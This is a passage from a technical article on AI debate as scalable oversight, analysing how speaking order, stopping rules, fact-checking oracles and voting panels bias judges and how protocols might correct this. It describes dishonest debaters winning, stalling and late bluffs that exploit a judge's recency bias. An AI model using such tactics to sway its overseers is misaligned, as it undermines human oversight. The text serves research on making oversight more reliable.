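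Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats in 2024 and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy. They concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was unimportant. However, mean accuracy is not very sensitive to order effects when the correct side is equally likely to speak first or second. In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge was right 84% of the time in one order and 64% in the other, but average accuracy fell by only six points. A smaller gap between the orders could easily go unnoticed, so a better test would compare how often the second speaker wins in each format.

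Some designs mix the two formats. Michael and colleagues had debaters open simultaneously and then take turns, which still left debater B with the last word. A designer could instead have the debaters take turns until the final round, then write their closing speeches simultaneously. Debaters could reply to each other without delay until then, and neither could answer the other's closing speech. None of the debate experiments described so far used this arrangement.

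Another option is to remove replies altogether. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a comparison condition in which two experts each wrote a five-turn argument independently, and the judge saw the two arguments in random order. This meant neither expert had a last-mover advantage, but they also couldn't expose each other's mistakes.

### Order swaps

Suppose Ada and Ben have written their speeches simultaneously, and the evidence favours Ada's answer by 0.4 in natural log-odds. An unbiased judge would give her answer a credence of 0.60, but their judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever side comes last.

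- With Ada last, the log-odds are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and the judge says 0.80.
- With Ben last, the log-odds are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the judge says 0.35.

Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.4 again, which is the unbiased credence of 0.60. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.58. The error is small here, but it grows with stronger evidence. When the unbiased log-odds are 2.0, averaging the probabilities gives 0.84 instead of the unbiased 0.88.

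If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, Ada wins in one order and Ben wins in the other. We can then tell that order decided the result, but not who should have won. With this judge, the two verdicts agree only when the unbiased credence is above 0.73 or below 0.27, so every closer debate ends in a tie. From credences, we can also calculate the size of the bias, which is half the difference between the two log-odds.

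Averaging log-odds can mislead when the judge is overconfident. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. In a quarter of the cases they counted, the model was still more than 98% confident after a swap had reversed its verdict. If a judge gives Ada's answer a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.02 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 0.82, and averaging the probabilities gives 0.51. The two verdicts almost completely contradict each other, so 0.51 is the more sensible summary.

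The calculation also assumes that the bonus for speaking last is the same in both orders. A judge might instead count the final speech twice. If the speeches within each round are then swapped, Ada's last speech counts double in one version and Ben's in the other. Averaged over the two versions, each of these speeches counts one and a half times, while earlier speeches count once. Suppose the evidence across all rounds favours Ada by 0.4, but the last round alone favours Ben by 1.0. The average is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and Ben wins. Swapping within rounds therefore removes the advantage of speaking last but leaves the extra weight on the last round.

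Swapping also requires some preparation. Khan's group wrote prompts that never mentioned position A, position B or the opponent's name, so that the speeches would make sense in either position. Each debater saw a version of the transcript with its own arguments first. The swap changed the answers' labels, their places in the list and the order of the speeches all at once, so it can cancel biases from all three but can't show which of them the judge had.

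Khan's group needed a swap partly because of how it arranged the answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, the correct answer always came first in the unswapped version. A judge that favored answer A would have looked more accurate than it was.

### What the swap test measured

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether judging the answers in both orders improved results. Mean accuracy did not change significantly, and variance fell slightly. Judges often preferred one answer position, more so in debate than in the other protocols, and using both orders did not change the average preference. The researchers concluded that randomising the positions is enough, without a second judgment.

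That advice is sound for measuring a judge's average accuracy. But the researchers averaged the scores from the two orders, and this average should match the one from random order. The judge in the 84% and 64% example averages 74% either way. Swapping the order might help if the two credences are combined into a single verdict on each question, but comparing mean scores can't detect that benefit.

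Khan's group showed judges the same speeches in both orders, whereas Kenton's group generated new debates for the reverse order. Any difference between a pair of verdicts in Kenton's test could therefore come from the new speeches as well as from the judge's bias.

A more informative experiment would take simultaneous debates, average the judge's credences from both orders of presentation, and measure how often the resulting verdict was right. The control should average two judgments of the same debate in the same order. Averaging any two judgments reduces random noise, and without this control that improvement could be mistaken for an effect of swapping the order.

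### Rerunning a debate with the speakers reversed

An experimenter can't swap the order of the speeches once a sequential debate is over. If Ben's speech about the paint appeared before Ada's speech about the cans, he would be rebutting a claim that nobody had made yet. To test the other order, the debaters have to argue again from the beginning, with Ben opening.

Running a debate twice takes many more model calls than judging one transcript in both orders. With one call per speech and one per verdict, a three-round debate takes seven calls. Judging it in both orders takes eight, and running it twice takes 14. Simultaneous debates can need a rerun too. In the version of Khan's experiment where human judges could question the debaters, the prompts used names and answer letters, so the researchers had to run each debate in both positions.

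Rerunning the debate addresses the last-mover advantage as well as the judge's own biases, because each side gets to answer the other's final speech once. If the two runs end at different credences, Kovařík and Carey's result about reversed debates implies that at least one is wrong. Averaging them cancels a constant advantage for the last speaker, but it doesn't correct an error that occurs in both runs. The speeches also differ between runs, so a single pair of verdicts can disagree by chance.

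When a debate is meant to find the right answer, a rerun has to reverse the order of the answers as well as the order of the models. In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues reran each sequential debate with the other model opening, and scored two wins for the same model as 1 and a split as 0.5. But the opener chose which answer to defend. If both models preferred "yes" when they opened, the case for "yes" came first in both runs, and any advantage for the second speaker helped "no" twice. The rerun still gave each model one turn in each position, which was what the researchers needed to rank the models.

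### Randomising who starts

The easiest change is to toss a coin before each debate to decide who speaks first. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* lists random turn-taking as a way to reduce both ordering bias and the influence of dominant speakers. Randomisation stops the order from systematically favouring the correct or the incorrect answer, though it can't make an individual judge fairer.

A judge can still make many errors when a coin toss decides who speaks last. Suppose the judge adds 1.0 to the last speaker's log-odds, and the evidence favours the correct answer by 0.4 in each of 100 debates. An unbiased judge would get all 100 right, but this judge gets about 50 right because the last speaker always wins. Running more debates makes the estimate of this judge's accuracy more precise but doesn't improve any of the verdicts.

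In training, the harm from an order bias depends on how debaters are rewarded. If each debater receives the judge's credence in its answer, the correct side averages 0.58, close to the 0.60 it would get from an unbiased judge, so most of the incentive remains. If debaters receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, both sides average 0.5. A designer who can't remove an order bias could therefore limit the harm by using the judge's credence as the reward.

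Coin tosses can also split the speaking orders unevenly. In 100 debates, the correct side will usually speak last between 40 and 60 times. For the judge who is right 84% of the time in one order and 64% in the other, average accuracy would then range from 72% to 76%. Assigning exactly half the debates to each order removes this variation without requiring more debates. Using both orders for every question also removes it, which may explain the small reduction in variance that Kenton and colleagues found.

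A protocol can't randomise the speaking order when a critic has to review a solution, and randomising it doesn't stop the last speaker from saving a doubtful claim for the end.

### A closing rebuttal for the side that opened

Where the order is fixed, a protocol can give the opener a final turn. If Ada opens and Ben replies, Ada then speaks again, so she can answer Ben's speech but he can't answer her second one. She might close with the passage in which the keeper's son fills a lamp from one of the cans. Ben may know that the lamp never lit, but he has no turn left to mention it. The rebuttal moves the last-mover advantage to Ada, and a judge with a recency effect would also now lean towards her.

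She also speaks twice, while Ben speaks once. A designer could compensate by allowing Ben as many words as she gets in her two speeches combined. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, the word limit applied to the critique and the rebuttal but not to the original solution, so the solver always had more room than the critic.

Researchers have tested closing rebuttals for their effect on accuracy, but not as a remedy for an order effect. In the training experiment that did so, the rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not the standard one, and the benefit could have come from the reply itself or from speaking last. A direct test of the remedy could start with sequential debates between equally capable debaters with randomly assigned answers, in which the second speaker wins 60% of the time. If adding a closing rebuttal by the opener raises the opener's share of wins from 40% to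 about 50%, the rebuttal has balanced the debate, but a rise to 60% would mean the advantage had only moved to the opener.

### Limits on final speeches

A protocol can restrict the last speech instead of changing who gives it. *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education* (2022) describes a classroom format in which the team opposing the motion always closes, but each team's last speaker is supposed to summarise its case and its most important arguments. Opponents may also interrupt a speech with a question or a brief piece of information, usually no more than about twice. This gives them a small chance to answer even the final speech. A debate between models could let the opponent insert one sentence into the closing speech, though none of the AI debate experiments above tried this.

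A stricter version bans new evidence at the end. Ben could still point out that the salvage crew's words leave open what was in the cans, but he could not mention for the first time that the keeper had been painting the railings. This prevents a late surprise, but if the cans did hold paint, it also keeps the judge from learning something true.

The ban on new evidence has to cover both sides' final speeches. If it covered only Ben's, Ada could produce the cans in her last speech, and he couldn't answer with new facts. Even when it covers both, it partly moves the problem back a round. In a three-round sequential debate, Ben could present new evidence at the end of round two, and Ada could reply in round three only by reinterpreting facts already presented.

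Liu and colleagues used such a ban on late surprises in all 68 of their debates, yet their judges were more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first. The ban therefore doesn't appear to reliably prevent order effects, although the evidence comes from only four stories. Because every debate used the ban, the experiment can't show whether it helped. The ban also has no obvious way of correcting an advantage for the first speaker.

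A rule against new evidence in closing speeches would be simple to enforce where the evidence consists of quotations. Khan's software checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and the same check could compare a closing speech with the earlier transcript. Khan's group, however, instructed debaters to keep introducing new quotations because repeating old ones brought no benefit. The rule would be harder to apply in mathematics or programming, where a counterexample calculated in the last speech might count as new evidence or as a consequence of the solution the judge has already seen.

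Length limits are much more common than bans on evidence. Khan's group introduced one because speeches often grew longer when revised in response to criticism, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the revised speeches won more often because they were better or just longer. They asked for 100 words and rejected speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150. If too few drafts passed, they cut the long ones short. Within these limits, one debater could still write more than twice as much as the other. Kenton's 2026 experiment used a penalty that grew with the number of excess words, so a critic could still benefit from a longer speech if it won enough extra votes.

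An equal limit on every turn keeps the last speaker from overwhelming the opponent with a long list of claims, but the opponent still can't answer the claims that fit. Khan's group measured how length affected persuasiveness, and Kenton's compared several limits during training, but neither varied the limit and the speaking order together. Researchers could test this directly by halving the limit for the final speech alone and measuring whether the last speaker wins less often. They would also have to check accuracy, because a shorter speech leaves an honest debater less room to explain a real mistake.

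## Protocols that change how and when the judge decides

Even with the best speaking order, a judge can decide at a bad moment or base the verdict on one speech. A protocol can also change when the judge may decide, what the judge must check first, and how many judges take part.

### When to stop

Most debate experiments fix the number of rounds in advance, which is easy to run but lets the debaters know which speech will go unanswered. Michael and colleagues wanted debaters to argue as if another turn might always follow, so they let the judge decide when to stop and took 0.05 off the judge's score for each extra round. The debaters had no such penalty, because it would have encouraged a losing debater to argue badly to lose faster.

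Under this scoring rule, another speech is worth hearing if the judge expects it to reduce their uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits. In the earlier example, the judge gives Ada's answer a probability of 0.80, and Ben's reply will move that to either 0.57 or 0.92. Hearing the reply raises the judge's expected score by 0.12, so the judge should hear it. At 0.95, a reply of the same quality would add only 0.04, so the judge should stop.

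Overconfident judges will therefore stop too soon. In the human debates, judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, and at that accuracy the same reply would be worth 0.08. Michael's group suggested rewarding correct verdicts more, which has the same effect as reducing the penalty for each round. With a penalty of 0.03, even the judge who is 95% confident would keep listening.

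Extra rounds can also be a waste. Judges of the GPT-4 debates scored −1.20 on average, worse than the −1 they could have scored by answering 50% and stopping immediately.

### A compulsory round after a swing

Michael and colleagues also suggested that judges should have to wait at least one more round after the openings and after any swing.

Suppose Ada is right about the lighthouse keeper, and the judge states a credence at the end of each round. After the openings, the judge gives Ada's answer 60%. In round two, Ada quotes the salvage crew on the full cans, Ben suggests that the cans held paint, and the judge drops to 40%. Without the rule, the judge would stop there and Ben would win. Instead, Ada gets a third round and quotes the passage in which the keeper's son fills a lamp from one of the cans. Ben objects that the lamp never lit, but the judge rises to 65%. Because the judge's credence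 has swung again, the rule adds a fourth round. Neither side adds anything new, and Ada wins.

The rule works only if the judge's credence is recorded often enough to show the swings. If Ben speaks last in every round and the judge always agrees with the last speaker, reports taken only at the end of each round would all favor Ben and never trigger the wait. Recording a credence after every turn would show the swings, but this judge would never settle, and the debate would never end unless the protocol set a maximum length.

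If a debate has a maximum length, a debater can try to stall until it is reached. Suppose the limit is five rounds, and the judge is at 60% for Ada after two but wants to hear more. In round three Ben claims, without evidence, that the supply boat missed its last two visits, and the judge falls to 45%. In round four Ada quotes the harbour log, which records both visits, and the judge returns to 60%. The judge would now stop and Ada would win, but the rule requires a fifth round because the judge has just swung back. Ben claims in the last speech that the oil tank leaked, and the debate ends with the judge at 45% again.

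Ben gained because the compulsory round let him make a new accusation. A narrower rule would limit that round to the argument that caused the swing. Under that rule, Ada could still have answered the suggestion about paint, but Ben could not have brought up the tank. Hiding the judge's credence would also help. Michael's debaters could see it, so a stalling debater would have known when a small push was enough to cross 50%.

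### Running credences or one verdict

Making judges wait after a large shift in belief requires them to report their credences throughout the debate, and reporting them may strengthen the recency effect that the wait is meant to limit. Asking only for a verdict at the end avoids this problem, but it leaves the shifts unrecorded and may favour the first speaker.

Asking a judge twice can change the answer even when the judge has seen nothing new. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models judge whether computer programs were correct, then asked them to take a second careful look. About one verdict in ten changed, and the share of programs on which all seven agreed rose from 43% to 84%. The second request was worded differently, which may have caused some of the changes.

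With model judges, a researcher can use separate copies of the model to track credences and to give the verdict. For each turn, a new copy reads the transcript up to that point and gives a credence. Another copy reads the whole debate once and gives the verdict, so no copy sees its own earlier answers. With people, the researcher could use two groups, one stating credences during the debate and the other deciding at the end. Swings in the first group's credences could then trigger the compulsory round without the second group committing early.

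### Claims instead of speeches

Another way to weaken order effects is to have the judge assess claims rather than speeches. Michael's judges had a side panel that listed the debaters' quotations in the order in which they appeared in the story, regardless of who had used them or when. All the judges had this panel, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A similar list could match each claim with its replies:

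| Claim | Reply | Further reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: the keeper wished the ships would go elsewhere | Ben: the entry is a year old and concerns noise | None, though Ada had another turn |
| Ben: the keeper opened the last listed can nine days before the wreck | Ada: the crew found two full cans | Ben: the cans may have held paint (Ada had no turn left) |

The list distinguishes points Ada chose not to answer from points she had no chance to answer. She chose not to defend the diary, which is some evidence that she couldn't. Her silence about the paint isn't evidence either way, because the debate was over before she could respond.

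A protocol could give the judge explicit criteria in advance for handling unanswered claims from the final turn. For example, such a claim might count only if a verified quotation supports it. Michael and colleagues suggest letting judges set norms of this kind with the debaters, such as a duty to respond to every claim. They also mention a stricter fallback, in which a debater wins only by giving positive proof. That would protect the judge from late bluffs, but the judge could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence, which much of debate's power depends on.

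Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, describe recursive debates, in which the debaters themselves divide a complex problem into simpler ones. A judge who settles only one of the simpler problems doesn't need to weigh six speeches from memory, although the order of arguments within that problem can still matter.

Finally, different readers could score different parts of the debate. If one reader sees only the exchange about the diary and rates it 1.2:1 for Ada, and another sees only the exchange about the oil and rates it 1.6:1 for Ben, the combined odds for Ada's answer are 0.75, or a credence of 0.43. The order in which the researcher combines the ratings doesn't change the result.

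Each reader has to score a whole exchange, because Ben's remark about paint makes no sense without the cans. The exchanges also mustn't overlap, or the cans could count twice, once as Ada's own argument and again as her reply to the ledger. The readers should be different people or fresh copies of a model, because the order of evidence seems to have changed how strong each piece looked to Qiao and Lagnado's participants.

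### A fact-checker with few questions

Checking claims can backfire when the judge can check only a few. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. The debaters could read a description of the world, but the judge could not. Instead, the judge could ask an oracle (another copy of the model that had the description) whether the text supported a specific claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

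| Questions allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure covers 318 debates, three on each question. The larger judge made 6 mistakes without the oracle and between 17 and 30 with it. The smaller judge's increase in mistakes is less certain, especially with one oracle question. With 20 oracle questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but it judged only 39 debates. It would probably have made at most one or two mistakes on those without the oracle.

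About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the oracle that undermined the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". A better oracle would prevent many of these errors.

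By contrast, in about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole case. A checked claim can dominate the verdict much as a final speech can. Before using up a question, a judge should work out whether the answer could change the verdict. The published figures combine both speaking orders, so they don't show whether checking changed the advantage of speaking first or last.

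### Panels that vote

Carro and colleagues (2026) also formed 72 groups of three judges, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted before and after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after. With equal votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With either method, 14 more groups were right after the debate than before, and weighting made only two more groups right after the debate than equal votes did.

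Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Three such judges, voting independently, would reach a correct majority about 67% of the time, so even ideal voting would have added only about five points. Weighting votes by confidence still made sense, since judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

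No panel method significantly raised the accuracy of groups of language models over the whole procedure. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy with weighted voting went from 52.5% before the debate to 55.3% after, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. A prompt assigned these models their beliefs, so the result may not apply to mistakes they make on their own.

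### Voting before discussion

Discussing a case before voting may remove the disagreement between judges that would have revealed a mistake. In Shu's main experiment, the seven models first judged each program alone, then saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Of the 270 verdicts that changed when the other six models had a clear majority, 260 (96.3%) moved towards that majority.

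That figure overstates the majority's influence. The majority was usually right, so models that reconsidered without seeing it would often have changed their verdicts the same way. In a control condition that gives stronger evidence, Shu showed the models random verdicts with stock justifications, and 89.5% of the changes still followed the displayed majority.

One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous decisions from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model disagreed in 16 of those cases. A developer who investigated every split vote would have found those 16 errors. After three rounds, the panel was wrong about 22 programs and was unanimous on all 22.

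Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. This could correct two of the panel's decisions before the discussion and none afterwards. These figures cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. Those programs were easier than the rest, and the results might have been different on harder ones.

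Discussion did not help Carro's human judges either. After they chatted for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Only panels of seven judges drawn from different models became more accurate during discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. They had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so their overall gain was only 3 points. These judges also had different personas, which may have mattered as much as the mix of models.

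In discussions, Carro and colleagues listed the models' contributions in reverse order in the second round, so that every model had the same average position. But the model that opened the first round then closed the second, where a recency effect would help it most. The researchers also assigned the true and false beliefs to positions at random, which stops any such advantage from favouring one answer across many debates.

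Discussion can even increase position bias. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model compare two answers and then discuss its verdict with a critic. They repeated the procedure with the answers swapped and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For DeepSeek-V3 on one set of questions, this share fell from 82% to 72% after the first exchange and did not recover. However, the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree, and verdicts also became less stable under changes unrelated to order, so the discussion may have made the judge less consistent in general.

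In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), discussion among small models lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. The judges already had the correct answer and only needed to decide whether a student's solution matched it, so discussion had less to add.

### Judges who share an order bias

Voting cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

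k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Laddha and colleagues found a similarly small benefit, with majority voting adding only 0.06 percentage points to the accuracy of their best judges.

A shared order bias creates this kind of correlation. In the earlier example, the evidence favours Ada's answer by 0.4 in log-odds, and the judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the last speaker's answer. Suppose a panel averages the log-odds of several such judges, each of whom also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

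| Panel | Sides with Ada when Ben is last | Sides with Ada when Ada is last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 27% | 92% | 60% |
| Eight judges, all reading the same order | 4% | Almost 100% | 52% |
| Eight judges, four reading each order | – | – | 87% |

Eight judges who all read Ben last do worse than one such judge, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes led a judge to the right answer but leaves the bias. If one coin toss sets the reading order for all eight, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by the formula they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. If half of them read in the opposite order, the bias cancels and the extra judges become useful.

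Reversing the order for half of the panel works for speeches that make sense in either order. In a sequential debate, that half would have to judge a rerun with the speaking order swapped. A panel of different models could also help if some favour the first speaker and others the last, as in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, but the designer would need to measure each model's bias before relying on the biases to cancel out.

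### Judge models that ignore position

A developer with full access to a model can change how it processes text. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced position bias to the rule that each word can draw only on the words before it and to the encoding of each word's position. In their tests, the rule tended to bias the model towards distant text and the encoding towards nearby text.

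Their method, PINE, changes both parts without retraining the model. When the model compares two answers, it can draw on each one while processing the other, and the words inside each answer keep their normal order. The model processes each answer as though it came last, then assigns positions by relevance, placing more relevant text closer. It calculates relevance without using the original order. Wang and colleagues prove that the output is the same whichever answer came first.

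PINE improved accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when models compared pairs of answers to reasoning problems, but it requires extra computation. In pilot tests, adding up the relevance of all the words in an answer without adjusting for length replaced the position bias with a length bias. Debaters trained against such a judge could learn to exploit the length bias instead.

Ma and colleagues also tested PINE on a critic instead of the judge, for cases where the developer can't modify the judge. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 79% of the time when it judged alone, 65% after three rounds with an ordinary copy of itself as critic, and 83% after three rounds with the PINE critic. The PINE critic was a different model, Qwen1.5-32B, which may explain some of the improvement. With Llama 3.3 70B as judge, the PINE critic made little difference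 on that set, and on another set the judge remained less consistent than when it judged alone. Adding PINE's verdict to a pool that another model used to reach its conclusion brought no considerable improvement.

PINE assumes that the order of the texts carries no information, which is true of two answers written independently but not of a dialogue. If PINE treated all the speeches in a sequential debate as interchangeable, the judge would give the same verdict whether Ben's remark about paint came before or after Ada mentioned the cans. The judge also couldn't tell from a speech's position whether the opponent had a chance to answer it.

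For a simultaneous debate, a developer could treat the two speeches within each round as interchangeable and keep the rounds in order. The method would need to be extended, because it handles only one set of interchangeable texts. This approach would remove the benefit of appearing second within a round, but the judge could still give the final round too much weight.
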